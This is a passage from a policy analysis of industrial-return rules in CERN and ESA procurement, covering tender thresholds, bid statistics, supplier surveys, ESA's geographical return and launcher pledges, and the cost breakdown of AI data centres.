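Hartley wrote that CERN's thresholds had been much lower than those of any other organisation. Lara's benchmark, which covers nine other bodies and treats one franc as one euro, supports a weaker claim. The table leaves out the European Spallation Source, a neutron laboratory in Sweden, because the benchmark gives no approval threshold for it.

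| Organisation | Committee approval from | Annual spending (millions) | Threshold as a share of spending | Full tender required from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA | 2 million | 2,500 | 0.08% | as needed |
| CERN before the reform | 750,000 | 500 | 0.15% | 200,000 |
| CERN since the reform | 1.5 million | 500 | 0.30% | 400,000 |
| ESO (telescopes in Chile) | 500,000 | 120 | 0.42% | 150,000 |
| SKAO (radio telescopes) | 500,000 | 115 | 0.43% | 200,000 |
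| ITER (fusion reactor) | 2.5 million | 350 | 0.71% | as needed |
| ESRF (X-ray source) | 500,000 | 50 | 1.0% | 50,000 |
| ILL (neutron source) | 500,000 | 50 | 1.0% | 25,000 |
| EMBL (molecular biology) | 1 million | 78 | 1.3% | as needed |
| Fusion for Energy | 20 million | 200 | 10% | 2 million |

Lara's slides give 1% for Fusion for Energy, but 20 million is 10% of 200 million. ESA and ITER also have other thresholds for some kinds of purchase.

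Four of these organisations had a lower approval threshold than CERN in absolute terms. CERN's was low only relative to its spending, and ESA's was lower by that measure. After the reform, CERN's threshold is still the second lowest by that measure, so its delegates review relatively small contracts.

ESA guarantees its members' industries a share of the work, but it requires a full tender only when needed. An organisation can therefore have a return rule without using two stages. The ILL and the ESRF require a full tender for much smaller purchases than CERN does.

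### What would remain without a return rule

The next table lists the steps in a large purchase of supplies. The reply times come from CERN (2024), which described the procedure to industry after the reform.

| Step | Time | If CERN ignored return |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers write the specification | Varies most | Unchanged |
| CERN sends out a market survey | Four weeks for replies | Firms would still have to qualify, but CERN could contact fewer |
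| CERN invites firms to tender | Four weeks or more for bids | Unchanged |
| CERN offers the lowest price to other bidders | One round, in a small share of tenders | Gone |
| Liaison officers see the bids (750,000 to 1.5 million francs) | Two weeks in the 2023 proposal | Gone or shorter |
| Finance Committee approves (above 1.5 million francs) | Up to 12 weeks | Probably kept |

The steps that exist only for industrial return are short. Lara's October 2023 plan included the two weeks for liaison officers to compensate the member states for contracts that would no longer go to the Finance Committee. CERN apparently kept some version of the idea, because its March 2024 task list for the reform included an e-mail template for contracts of 750,000 to 1.5 million francs.

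The liaison officers' right to propose firms adds no separate step. They propose them within the four weeks that the other firms have to reply, according to *Selection of companies*, a guide from UKRI, the British research funding body that STFC belongs to.

Firms have about eight weeks in total to answer, in a process that takes nine months or more. CERN's own work takes up most of the rest, and CERN told project teams that the timetable depends mostly on how quickly they produce the technical documents. CERN's *RACI Matrix*, an internal list of who does what in a purchase, also allows buyers to skip the survey and reuse the results of a similar one from the last 12 months, or 18 months for prototypes.

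Balancing may also slow CERN down by giving its buyers more work. CERN sent each market survey to an average of 27 firms in 2018 and 44 in 2023. The average number that expressed interest rose only from 9.5 to 11.6. Some of the extra invitations probably went to firms in low-return countries, since better balance was one of CERN's main aims for 2021 to 2025, but CERN doesn't break them down by country. Lara reported in 2024 that the number of procedures per buyer had doubled since 2019 and that some staff had burned out. A buyer with twice as many tenders will take longer over each, whatever caused the increase.

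Oversight therefore causes a larger and clearer delay than balancing does. The Finance Committee alone accounts for about three months on a large contract. The return rules probably cause a direct delay of a few weeks at most, and on many contracts they cause none.

### Whether slow tenders put firms off

Lara argued that long procedures for fairly small contracts reduced the number of bids. CERN's study of its tenders from 2018 to 2023 gives this some support. Only 37% of the 7,665 firms that CERN invited to price enquiries sent a bid. The table gives the figures by year, assuming that every firm that neither declined nor ignored the enquiry sent a bid.

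| Year | Price enquiries | Firms invited per enquiry | Share that bid | Bids per enquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 180 | 9.1 | 41% | 3.7 |
| 2019 | 98 | 9.0 | 42% | 3.8 |
| 2020 | 114 | 10.9 | 39% | 4.3 |
| 2021 | 90 | 11.1 | 31% | 3.4 |
| 2022 | 151 | 10.4 | 31% | 3.3 |
| 2023 | 135 | 9.9 | 36% | 3.6 |

Firms became less willing to answer in 2021 and 2022, and CERN partly compensated by inviting more firms. These were already three-month procedures, so slowness can't be the main reason. Technical staff told the project team that many firms were at capacity, with orders booked 6 to 12 months ahead. They also described CERN as a demanding client that buys in low volumes.

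In full tenders, by contrast, the number of bids per invitation to tender fell from 4.9 in 2020 to 3.5 in 2023 because CERN invited fewer firms, 5.9 per tender instead of 8.2. The share of invited firms that bid stayed at about 60%. The study doesn't show whether fewer firms had qualified or CERN had become more selective.

The wait for the Finance Committee doesn't seem to deter firms once they have been invited to bid. Before the reform, the committee had to approve contracts above 750,000 francs. About 55% of invited firms bid for contracts between 750,000 and 5 million francs, compared with 56% for smaller ones. Size matters at the market survey, where about 26% of the firms CERN contacted expressed interest in contracts of up to 5 million francs, compared with 34% for larger ones. This fits Lara's argument that many firms won't begin a long procedure for a modest contract.

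CERN says that the higher thresholds have encouraged more firms to take part, but its report for 2025 doesn't give the number of bids. CERN could check by comparing the number of bids for the 65 price enquiries with the number for its older tenders of similar size. From 2018 to 2023, invitations to tender for contracts of 200,000 to 750,000 francs drew 3.8 bids on average. If the 65 enquiries drew about as many, CERN saved six months on each without losing competition.

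### How often firms blame the return rules

In the market surveys, firms gave country of origin as their reason for 9 of about 1,630 refusals, or 0.6%. 678 firms said the work was outside their field, 344 could not meet the technical requirements, and 156 lacked capacity.

Firms rarely complained about time at this stage either. Only 8 cited timescales, and 3 cited the complexity of the process. Timescales were the most common procedural reason for refusing an invitation to tender, but procedural reasons made up only 12% of those refusals. A firm that cites timescales may mean that the procedure takes too long or that it had too little time to prepare a bid. Liaison officers asked CERN for longer deadlines. If CERN shortened the bidding period to save time, it could lose some of the bidders it hoped to attract.

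These answers probably understate how much the return rules matter. Most firms that receive a market survey don't reply, so they never give a reason. A Swiss firm that expects a rival to match its price might tick "competitiveness" instead of "country of origin", and 26 firms did choose competitiveness. CERN also doesn't count firms that it excluded from a limited tender as refusals, because it never invited them.

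Even if all 26 of those firms had meant the return rules, the share would rise only from 0.6% to about 2%, so the rules seem unlikely to drive away large numbers of bidders.

Buying only within the membership may restrict competition more than the balancing rules do. A preference for Norway over France makes little difference if only two firms in the whole membership make the product. In its report for 2025, CERN wrote that it often has few possible suppliers of radiofrequency equipment, such as the high-power tubes that feed energy to particle beams, because of demanding requirements and limited competition in the member states. It has placed research and development orders to help more firms become able to supply this equipment.

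### A ceiling on the cost of limited tenders

Lara warned that limited tenders could raise prices, but she didn't estimate by how much. CERN's own limits allow a rough upper bound. If it limited 15% of its tenders by value, and always paid the highest permitted premium of 20% over a parallel open tender, the extra cost would be

0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

or 3% of the total value of its tenders. On the 269 million francs of supplies in 2023, that is about 8 million. The true maximum is lower, because the permitted premium shrinks as contracts grow. If all the limited contracts were above 1 million francs, where it is 10%, the ceiling would be 1.5%, or about 4 million francs.

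Under the limits Lara proposed in October 2023, the ceiling would have been 6% (0.20 × 0.30) if her cap on the number of limited tenders had also applied to their value.

The 3% ceiling holds only if CERN runs an open tender alongside every limited one, because otherwise nothing limits the premium. In McAfee and McMillan's simulations, the price was 25% higher when only two favoured firms were left to bid. At that premium, limited tendering would cost 3.75% of the total. The ceiling also excludes any rise in the open price from dividing the order.

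A cost of 8 million francs would be noticeable but not dramatic. For comparison, Lara's staff recorded 7.3 million francs of what they called fixed savings on purchases at the end of 2023. The realistic cost of limited tendering is well below the 8 million ceiling, which CERN would reach only if it hit its limit on value and paid the highest permitted premium on every contract.

### What suppliers say they gain

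Governments might accept a higher price if the contracts did enough for their firms. In November 2024, CERN sent a questionnaire to 1,569 suppliers that it had paid more than 50,000 francs in 2022 and 2023, and 502 (32%) replied (CERN, 2025).

Nearly all respondents (98%) would recommend CERN as a client, and 71% reported a positive effect on sales. About 65% had improved their products or services, 47% had developed new ones, 52% had found or opened new markets, and 25% had hired staff because of their work for CERN. The share reporting a gain in technical knowledge is 70% in the text of CERN's report but 77% in its chart.

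CERN compared these figures with those from the 2017 survey that Horridge cited. *Big science, learning, and innovation*, by Massimo Florio, Francesco Giffoni, Anna Giunta and Emanuela Sirtori, used the same survey. In 2017, only 18% of firms had found or opened new markets, and 48% had improved their products. CERN called the increase a clear positive trend, but the 2017 survey went to firms that had helped to build the Large Hadron Collider, while the new one went to recent suppliers of every kind. It seems unlikely that working with CERN became almost three times as effective at opening markets in seven years. Differences between the firms, or in how the surveys worded the question, more likely explain the rise.

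The low response rate is another problem. About 234 of the 502 firms that responded said they had developed a new product. The true share could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the 1,067 firms that didn't answer had done so, to 83%, if all of them had. Firms that had a good experience are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire for their customer.

### Why these gains don't justify spreading contracts

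Like the 2017 survey, CERN's survey covered only firms that had already won work, with no losing bidders for comparison. The winners may have been better from the start, since CERN selects suppliers that can meet unusual requirements. An innovative company is more likely both to win a CERN contract and to launch a new product, even if neither leads to the other.

A better study would compare firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. CERN keeps the bids for every tender, so a researcher could take the winner and the runner-up in each invitation to tender and follow their sales, staff and patents for five years. With roughly a hundred invitations a year, this would soon produce several hundred pairs. A cruder comparison group would be the firms in CERN's supplier database, about 27% of the total, that CERN has contacted in the last eight years but never given an order.

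Even proof that contracts help suppliers would not show that CERN should steer contracts towards particular countries. Suppose a contract would be worth 200,000 francs to a Norwegian firm and 180,000 to the French firm that would win it without steering. Steering the contract to Norway then adds only 20,000 francs of benefit for the members as a whole, because France loses 180,000. If the Norwegian firm also charges CERN 30,000 francs more, the members lose 10,000 francs overall, even though a survey of the Norwegian firm would find a benefit of 200,000.

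Spreading contracts is therefore worthwhile on these grounds only if firms in poorly balanced countries gain more from them than the firms they displace. A firm that has never worked for CERN may learn more from its first order than a regular supplier in Geneva learns from its fiftieth, but the newcomer might lack the engineers to use what it learns.

CERN already has some of the survey answers it would need to investigate this. Firms in the 12 countries now eligible for limited tenders returned 101 of the 502 questionnaires, while Swiss and French firms returned 203. CERN published its suppliers' satisfaction by country, but not what they had learned or sold. Comparing the two groups, and first-time with regular suppliers, would be a much better guide to the value of balancing than the overall averages.

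The kind of work probably matters at least as much as the country. In vacuum and low-temperature equipment, particle detectors, and optics, 75% of suppliers had developed new products, compared with an average of 47%. That supports Hartley's objection that the return coefficient ignores a contract's level of technology, though much of the detector work falls outside the return rules.

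## Choosing between an advantage and a guaranteed share

CERN's preferences redirect only a small part of its spending, and most of its members remain below the target for supplies. ESA has guaranteed its members shares of the work since its creation in 1975, under a principle called *juste retour*, or geographical return. Its experience is therefore the best guide to what CERN would gain and lose by doing the same.

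### Mandatory and optional money

ESA's 23 member states fund it in two ways. Its Convention requires every member to contribute to the mandatory activities, chiefly space science and the agency's basic running costs. Each state's payment for these depends on its national income, as at CERN.

All other programmes, such as rockets, navigation, telecommunications and human spaceflight, are optional, and each government decides which to join and how much to pay. The UK Space Agency's *Evaluating the benefits of the UK's investments in the European Space Agency* (2025), a study by RAND Europe and Ipsos, puts Britain's pledge at the 2022 ministerial meeting at 1.89 billion euros. About 38% of that was for the mandatory activities, and the government could choose which optional programmes to fund with the rest.

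ESA collects these pledges at ministerial meetings, usually every three years. At the November 2025 meeting in Bremen, governments pledged 22.3 billion euros, the most in ESA's history. ESA (2025) put the increase since 2022 at 31%, or 17% after inflation.

### How ESA calculates return

*Annex V* of the ESA Convention, available on the website of the Japanese space agency JAXA, sets out ESA's basic rule on industrial policy. It defines a return coefficient with the same formula as CERN's, but ESA counts contracts when it awards them, while CERN counts payments. ESA also calculates one overall coefficient for mandatory and optional programmes together, unless the countries in a programme unanimously agree to leave it out.

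The two organisations also assign contracts to countries differently. For supplies, CERN looks only at where the goods are made. ESA considers where a firm has its registered office, management and research centres, as well as where it will do the work, and its Council decides doubtful cases.

ESA, unlike CERN, then weights each contract by its "technological interest". Suppose it awards contracts worth 1,000 million euros, including 100 million for a building that counts at half its value, so the weighted total is 950 million. (The weight of one half is invented, as ESA's Council sets the real ones.) Two countries each pay 10% of the budget and win contracts worth 100 million. The country that puts up the building has 50 / 950, or 5.3%, of the weighted total and a coefficient of 0.53. The country that makes instruments has 10.5% and a coefficient of 1.05.

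### The minimum and what happens below it

The ideal coefficient in Annex V is 1. The Council sets a lower limit for each period, which may never be below 0.8. ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* explains that since March 1997 the main rule has required each country to reach a set ratio by the end of a given period. It gives the ratio only as "X per cent", with 0.98 as an example, so firms cannot learn the current minimum from it.

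European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* reports that in practice ESA achieves a return of 0.9 to 0.95 for all its members over five years. Not every member can have a coefficient in that range, because the weighted average is always 1, as at CERN. The range probably describes the countries with the lowest returns.

ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter and reviews them formally every three years. If a country is below the limit at a review, the Director General must propose measures to correct this within a year under the normal purchasing rules. If the imbalance persists, the Director General must make new proposals that put correcting it ahead of those rules. CERN's rules do not go that far. A country can stay below CERN's target for decades without any change in the advantages its firms receive.

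Britain recently corrected a smaller shortfall without that last resort. Payload's *UK Reports Record ESA Contract Wins in 2024* says that in 2022 British organisations received 93p for every pound the country contributed to ESA, and that this had risen to 99p by the end of 2024. The British government had paid for programmes to help firms and universities bid, and it valued the improvement at 134 million euros in extra contracts.

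These pence figures are easy to misread because they leave out ESA's overheads. If ESA spent 80 cents of every euro on contracts, a country with a coefficient of 1 would get back 80 cents. The remaining British deficit was 41 million euros, according to the UK Space Agency's summary of its evaluation. If that is about 1% of the British money in the calculation, the total is roughly 4 billion euros, more than two ministerial rounds of British pledges. One good year therefore changes ESA's figure much less than CERN's.

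### A country that pays a tenth

In Bremen, 12 countries subscribed 1,020.6 million euros to support operations of Ariane 6, Europe's largest rocket. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), the official record of the Bremen pledges, shows that Italy promised 101.4 million euros, or 9.9% of the total.

Suppose a country pays 10% of an optional ESA programme that awards contracts worth 1,000 million euros, all with the same weight. Its firms need contracts worth 100 million euros to reach a coefficient of 1. For a large project, ESA usually signs one contract with a prime contractor, which designs the whole and subcontracts parts of the work. Many ESA tenders include requirements for how the bidder subcontracts.

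If the prime contractor does 600 million of the work in its own factories in other countries, only 400 million is left for subcontractors. A country that pays for a tenth of the programme then needs a quarter of the subcontracts to get a tenth of the work.

Suppose the country's firms can win 70 million at competitive prices. The prime contractor still has to place 30 million there, and the only firm that can do the work charges 15% more than the best bidder elsewhere. That bidder would have charged 26.1 million, so the programme pays 3.9 million extra, or 0.4% of its total cost. The extra cost does not show up in the coefficient, because the full 30 million counts as return. A higher price also lets the prime contractor meet its requirement by placing less work in the country.

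A guaranteed share may also delay the work. If no firm in the country can make any of the remaining parts, the prime contractor has to train one, or divide a part that a single factory would have made faster.

ESA judges return across all its programmes over several years, so a country does not need exactly 10% of the work in each one. But ESA can set return requirements for a single programme to keep it from upsetting the overall balance.

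### Ariane 6 and the evidence on cost

In Bremen, governments put new money into three programmes for Ariane 6, and their shares were very different in each. The percentages are rounded and leave out money that governments had pledged earlier.

| Programme | New money (million euros) | France | Germany | Italy | Spain | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the rocket | 145.9 | 28% | 61% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
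| Support for its operation, 2023–2028 | 454.5 | 60% | 24% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| New programme to strengthen its operation | 1,020.6 | 53% | 16% | 10% | 7% | 15% |

The factories are much harder to change than the shares. ArianeGroup, the prime contractor, assembles the main stage near Paris and the upper stage in Bremen. Germany pays 61% of one budget and 16% of another, but ArianeGroup cannot move a production line to match, so it has to make up the difference with other work.

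It is harder to show how much this costs. Critics of geographical return often cite Ariane 6, which first flew in July 2024, about four years late. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which the EU commissioned, called the rule a major obstacle to Europe's adapting to the launch market. According to European Spaceflight, Draghi argued that rigid allocation of contracts made the industry less efficient and less innovative. Advanced Television's *ESA contemplates major rule change* (2024) claims more specifically that the rule has frequently forced prime contractors to choose subcontractors from a particular country and that people often blame it for manufacturing delays. Neither estimates the extra cost or the time lost.

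ESA's defence of geographical return is also an assertion. *ESA relaxes prove-it-first requirement for small launchers* (de Selding, 2023) reports ESA's view that the policy could not be blamed for the Ariane 6 delay. The governments paying for the rocket were less certain, and in a 2022 statement reported by SpaceWatch.Global they called for reflection on how to distribute the work of building and operating Ariane 6 and the smaller Vega C.

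Auditors have come closer to estimating the cost of geographical return. In 2009 the European Court of Auditors examined Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, whose early development ESA managed. It found that the validation phase was five years late and that its cost had nearly doubled, from 1.1 billion to 2.1 billion euros. It blamed this partly on member states that had intervened for their own industries and held up decisions. But it did not separate their effect from that of other causes, such as technical problems and weak management, so not all of the increase can be attributed to geographical return.

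The best measurements come from outside the space industry, such as the losses on timber sales that the US Forest Service reserved for small firms. Satellites are very different from timber, but the mechanism is similar because a prime contractor that must buy in one country has fewer bidders to choose from.

The evidence makes it likely that geographical return raises ESA's costs, and the example above shows how. But the evidence doesn't show whether the increase is 1% or 20%. A researcher could narrow the range by comparing the prices of subcontracts that a prime contractor had to place in a particular country with the prices of those it could place anywhere.

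### Why governments may pay more under a guarantee

The case for the rule is that governments would pledge less without it, and a lower price per satellite is of little use to ESA if it has much less money to buy them. SpaceNews reported that countries may hesitate to fund ESA without a guarantee of contracts for their companies. Géraldine Naja, then ESA's director of commercialisation, credited the rule with building a very strong supply chain in Europe. After a Council meeting in December 2024, Director General Josef Aschbacher said the member states had confirmed how important the rule was to them.

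These are also assertions by people with an interest in the rule, but the pledges partly support them. Governments put their optional money into programmes where their own firms are strong. In Bremen, Spain alone paid the full 325 million euros for one group of Earth observation satellites. Italy paid half of a programme to strengthen the operation of Vega C, whose main contractor is Italian. An older FlightGlobal article, *Calls made for flexibility and reduced political interference in space contracts*, put the Italian share of the original Vega programme at 70%. Britain put no new money into the three Ariane 6 programmes, but at the 2022 meeting it covered around 60% of the budget of Vigil, a space weather mission, and almost 90% of a programme for radioisotope power systems.

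Governments can also move this money. The record of the Bremen pledges shows that Britain took 78 million euros out of TRUTHS, a climate satellite it had led. A programme that too few governments want gets less. SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding* (2025) reports that ESA asked for 3.773 billion euros for exploration and received 2.976 billion, or 79%.

The pattern has another possible explanation. Italy might pay for Vega because it wants an Italian rocket, in which case it would not need a rule that sends Italian money to Italian firms. Britain's return coefficient was about 0.93 in 2022, a modest shortfall, but it still raised its pledge that year by 237 million euros, or 14%, over the previous round.

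Some arithmetic shows how much the rule would have to bring in to pay for itself. Suppose it raises the money that governments pledge by a fraction m and the cost of the work by a fraction c. The amount of work that ESA can buy then changes by the factor

(1 + m) / (1 + c)

ESA gets more work under the rule if m is greater than c, and less if m is smaller. If the rule raises all prices by 10%, the 22.3 billion euros pledged in Bremen buys what 20.3 billion would buy without it. Abolishing the rule would then get ESA more work only if governments withdrew less than 9% of their pledges.

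That is not a large margin. The Spanish satellites and the programme for new rockets described below, in which governments mostly paid for their own firms, together account for 5.5% of the Bremen total. However, a euro that a government would withdraw in this way may be worth less than a euro to the other members, because it pays for something only one country badly wanted.

Britain justifies its own pledges mainly by their economic benefits. The UK Space Agency's evaluation found that each pound Britain spends on ESA returns 7.49 pounds to the economy. The same summary estimates a total benefit of 7.0 billion pounds and total costs of 2.4 billion, or only 2.9 pounds for each pound, so the two results must rest on different definitions. Both estimate what Britain gains from membership without separating the effect of the return rule from the effect of the missions, which limits their use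 here.

### ESA's attempt to reverse the order

A return coefficient is a ratio, so ESA can bring it to 1 by changing either a country's work or its contribution. Under *juste retour*, the contribution is fixed and ESA moves the work. In 2024 ESA began planning the opposite, which it called "fair contribution". Toni Tolker-Nielsen, ESA's director of space transportation, explained the idea in European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge*. Firms would form whatever teams suited the project, and governments would then adjust their contributions to match where the work had gone.

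The first test was the European Launcher Challenge, a competition for companies developing small rockets. According to *ESA extends deadline for European Launcher Challenge proposals*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, ESA expected to choose two or three companies. It chose five, from four countries, before governments had pledged any money. ESA's *European Launcher Challenge preselected challengers unveiled* gives a target of 169 million euros for each company.

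Governments then subscribed 902 million euros, most of it for particular firms. The table shows who paid. The contract values are from ESA's *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge* (2026).

| Firm | Home country | Pledged for the firm (million euros) | Share from its own government | Contract signed by August 2026 (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaiaSpace | France | 184.2 | 97% | Nearly complete |
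| PLD Space | Spain | 169.1 | Over 99% | 158.9 |
| Rocket Factory Augsburg | Germany | 190.5 | 95% | 186.9 |
| Isar Aerospace | Germany | 205.7 | 86% | 197.8 |
| Orbex | United Kingdom | 34.9 | 62% | None announced |

Governments did not assign the remaining 118 million to any firm, and 112 million of that was British. Of the money they did assign, 93% went to firms from their own countries. Much of the rest went to foreign firms with current or planned work in the paying country. Norway paid 25 million towards Isar's rocket, which launches from a Norwegian spaceport, and Britain put 10 million into Rocket Factory Augsburg, which plans to launch from a British one.

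ESA freed the firms from return requirements, but the outcome was very close to what those requirements would have produced. Each government paid for its own firm, and each contract came to 94% to 98% of the sum pledged for it. Competition did some good, since ESA's evaluators judged each proposal's engineering and business case before signing. But how much each firm received depended on what its own government would pay. In *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules*, de Selding had reported that some in the industry doubted whether governments would accept the new approach. The pledges suggest that those doubts were justified, though governments regard these rockets as national projects and might be less protective of a weather instrument.

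ESA has aimed to simplify its main rule. In June 2024 the Council passed a resolution on applying it more flexibly. That December, a working group of officials, governments and industry recommended fewer "return lines" (presumably the separate budgets within which ESA has to balance the work) and broader programmes that leave more freedom inside them. Both would help with problems like the three sets of shares for Ariane 6. *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, by the European space industry association Eurospace, described the reform as a delicate balance between leaner purchasing and protecting members' investments, especially those of members with young space industries.

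ESA had planned to put a revised policy to a vote at the Bremen meeting. Afterwards it announced two resolutions, on the future of Europe in space and on the budget for mandatory activities. The Brussels Times' *ESA outlines 'realistic' space ambitions ahead of key funding and policy decisions* (2026) covered the October 2026 Council, where delegates prepared for another ministerial meeting in Rome on 15 December, and mentioned no change to the return rule. The obligation in Annex V therefore appears to stand.

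Mergers may change how ESA's return requirement works. Airbus, Thales and Leonardo plan to combine their satellite businesses, and Agence Europe reported that Aschbacher promised to take the merger into account in ESA's industrial policy. A single company with factories in several large member states could meet much of its return requirement by moving work between its own sites. ESA would then have fewer rival bidders, and smaller countries might get fewer subcontracts.

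### Balancing over more programmes or a single project

OCCAR, which manages joint weapons programmes such as the A400M transport aircraft for six European states, has rules that fall between CERN's and ESA's. In its 1998 convention, the members gave up calculating industrial return on each programme and agreed to seek an overall balance across many programmes and years. A country that gets little work on an aircraft can make up for it on a ship ten years later.

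Balancing returns across programmes lets programme managers choose better suppliers, but governments have to be patient. It also works badly for a country that joins only one or two programmes, which has nothing to offset a bad result. CERN already does something similar. It counts all supplies together over four years and sets no target for any single project.

The SKA Observatory, which is building radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa, largely matched packages of construction work to member countries in advance, under a principle called "fair work return". Firms then competed within those countries. The method suits a project with a known list of parts, because governments can ask for packages that their industries are good at. Its weakness is that a country may have only two or three firms capable of competing for a package. CERN could use the method for a new machine with thousands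 of similar components, but it would be hard to use for day-to-day purchases, which CERN cannot list years ahead.

### CERN and ESA compared

| | CERN | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| What a country is promised | Advantages for its firms in tenders, but no amount of work | Work roughly in proportion to its contribution, with a minimum coefficient of at least 0.8 |
| When the rule applies | When CERN chooses firms and compares bids, using a status that lasts a year | In the requirements of each tender, then at a review every three years |
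| Who bears the cost | Often the lowest bidder, who loses the contract to a firm that matches its price. CERN pays more in some limited tenders | The paying governments, through dearer or later missions, and the prime contractors, who have to find the subcontractors |
| Effect on competition | Small in most tenders, but large in the minority that CERN limits | Prime contractors may compete freely, but a subcontract may be open to firms from only one country |
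| Effect on willingness to pay | Probably small, because national income determines each share | Probably large for optional programmes, though nobody has measured it |

CERN and ESA differ most when a preference doesn't win a country enough work. CERN accepts the outcome of its tender, while ESA has to keep adjusting until the country has its share, so firms there know that work will eventually come to them. That certainty may help a small space industry that needs years to build up skills, but it raises prices, because a firm that expects to get the work anyway has little reason to bid low.

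### Whether compulsory contributions explain CERN's softer rule

A CERN member cannot respond to a poor return by contributing less to the programmes where it gets no work, because its contribution depends on its national income. A guarantee would bring CERN almost no extra money, so m in the formula above would be close to zero and any rise in cost would be a net loss.

CERN's figures allow a rough estimate of that loss. In 2019–2022, Switzerland, France and Italy's combined share of CERN's supplies was about 22 percentage points higher than their combined share of its budget. A full guarantee would have to shift at least that much of the spending to other members, or about 59 million francs a year at 2023 levels, and Swiss firms would lose about four-fifths of their orders. If the new suppliers charged 5% to 12% more, the range assumed earlier for limited tenders, CERN would pay an extra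 3 million to 7 million francs a year. If it had to limit every tender to meet the guaranteed shares, the extra cost would be 13 million to 32 million francs a year, or up to 2.6% of the members' contributions.

ESA's science programme weakens this argument. Contributions to it are compulsory and based on national income, yet ESA still counts them in its coefficient and can set return requirements for them. If compulsory payment were enough to make governments accept a softer rule, ESA could have exempted science long ago. It probably hasn't partly because the same ministers fund both the compulsory and optional programmes, and a minister unhappy about science contracts can respond by contributing less to an optional programme. ESA's Convention also requires all members to agree on the budget for mandatory activities, so each has a veto.

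Contributions to CERN are also less compulsory than they look. The Convention fixes how members divide the bill, but the Council decides its size, and delegates who think their country gets too little in return can argue for a smaller one. A country can also leave. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and Austria announced in 2009 that it would leave but reversed the decision within weeks. Both countries complained mainly about the cost of membership, not a lack of contracts. Still, a government that wants to defend that cost at home will look for contracts it can cite, as British ministers did.

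Hartley told the MPs that the kind of purchase also matters. ESA's prime contractors can divide a project among countries in a single negotiation, whereas CERN's buyers would have to decide tender by tender which country's turn it was. CERN might find ESA's rule too cumbersome even if contributions were optional.

Compulsory contributions are therefore probably necessary for CERN's rule, but they do not fully explain it. The voluntary funding of detectors at the Large Hadron Collider supports this. National institutes pay for large parts of the detectors, and many contribute equipment they have had built at home. Those countries secure their return before CERN buys anything, so no tender rule is needed.

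CERN's proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider would probably need money beyond the regular contributions. Because governments could refuse to pay this extra money, they would be in a much better position to ask for guaranteed work than they are now. If CERN accepts the extra contributions in cash under its present purchasing rules, it will find out to what extent its members have accepted the lack of a guaranteed share because they had no choice.

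## Buying computing when the chips come from outside the membership

CERN counts servers, disks and network equipment as supplies and buys them through the same kinds of tender as magnets or cranes, with no separate return rule for computers. Its data centres hold more than 10,000 servers. In 2025 CERN bought more processor servers and storage for the data from the Large Hadron Collider, and new switches for a network that connects over 13,000 devices.

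The two limited tenders for processor servers and disk storage that Unnervik reported for 2022 led to six contracts. Firms in many countries assemble these fairly standard products from parts bought on the world market, so a country can have a qualified bidder without a chip industry.

CERN's rule on country of origin also helps such firms. Suppose a Dutch firm assembles servers worth 1 million francs from 700,000 francs of American and Taiwanese parts. If CERN treats the assembly as the last major transformation, the whole million counts for the Netherlands, although at most 300,000 francs stay there. If the firm resells finished servers from Taiwan instead, none of the money counts for the Netherlands.

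CERN depends on Taiwan more directly for the custom chips in its particle detectors. During the chip shortage of 2022, it had to negotiate at length to keep access to two contract manufacturers, Taiwan's TSMC and the American firm GlobalFoundries, and some deliveries took more than 50 weeks. CERN said in its report for 2025 that it was closely monitoring the geopolitical situation around TSMC. These chips barely affect the return coefficients, because the experiments pay for most of them.

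The foreign origin of chips is a minor complication for CERN, but it would affect the largest item in the budget of an AI laboratory run by several states.

### Where the money goes in an AI data centre

The broker Bernstein estimated in late 2025 that a data centre with a capacity of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs about 35 billion dollars to build. The breakdown in Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) assumes cabinets ("racks") of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each rack needs 3.4 million dollars of computing hardware and 2.5 million of physical infrastructure. The shares in the table are Bernstein's, except for the last row, which is the remainder. The judgements about suppliers are not Bernstein's.

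| Part | Share of construction cost | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 39% | Nvidia and a few rivals, with most production in Taiwan |
| Networking | 13% | Several firms for cables and ordinary switches, few for the fastest links |
| Ordinary processors | 3% | A few designers, mostly American |
| Storage | 1–1.5% | Many assemblers, but few makers of disks and memory chips |
| Electrical and mechanical systems, including generators (6%), transformers (5%), backup power (4%) and cooling (4%) | About a third | Firms in many European countries |
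| Construction and other costs | About 10% | Mostly firms near the site |

Later estimates give computing hardware a larger share. The research group Epoch AI put the typical cost at 44 billion dollars per gigawatt of server power, including 30 billion (68%) for computing hardware. In 2026 the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles servers, put the cost at up to 47 billion per gigawatt for a data centre with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, that includes up to 3,557 racks at about 9.1 million each, or 32 billion dollars (69%). Foxconn sells racks, so its figure may be too high, but it is close to Epoch AI's.

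The servers also wear out or become outdated long before the building does. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers account for 60% of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, with construction costs spread over the life of each part. The modelled total is 8.5 billion dollars a year, but it would be about 13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years and about 7 billion if it lasted seven.

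Electricity costs surprisingly little by comparison. The model assumes that the servers run at 71% of capacity on average, that cooling and other losses add 14%, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The annual bill is then

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × 0.0834 dollars ≈ 590 million dollars

or about 7% of the yearly cost. Bernstein assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is probably more realistic for much of Europe, and got 1.3 billion dollars.

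These estimates are all for gigawatt sites, mostly American, and a joint laboratory would probably start much smaller. The proportions should still be a fair guide, because most of the hardware comes in identical racks. Between 30% and 45% of the construction money could go to firms in many countries, and the rest would go mainly to a few equipment sellers.

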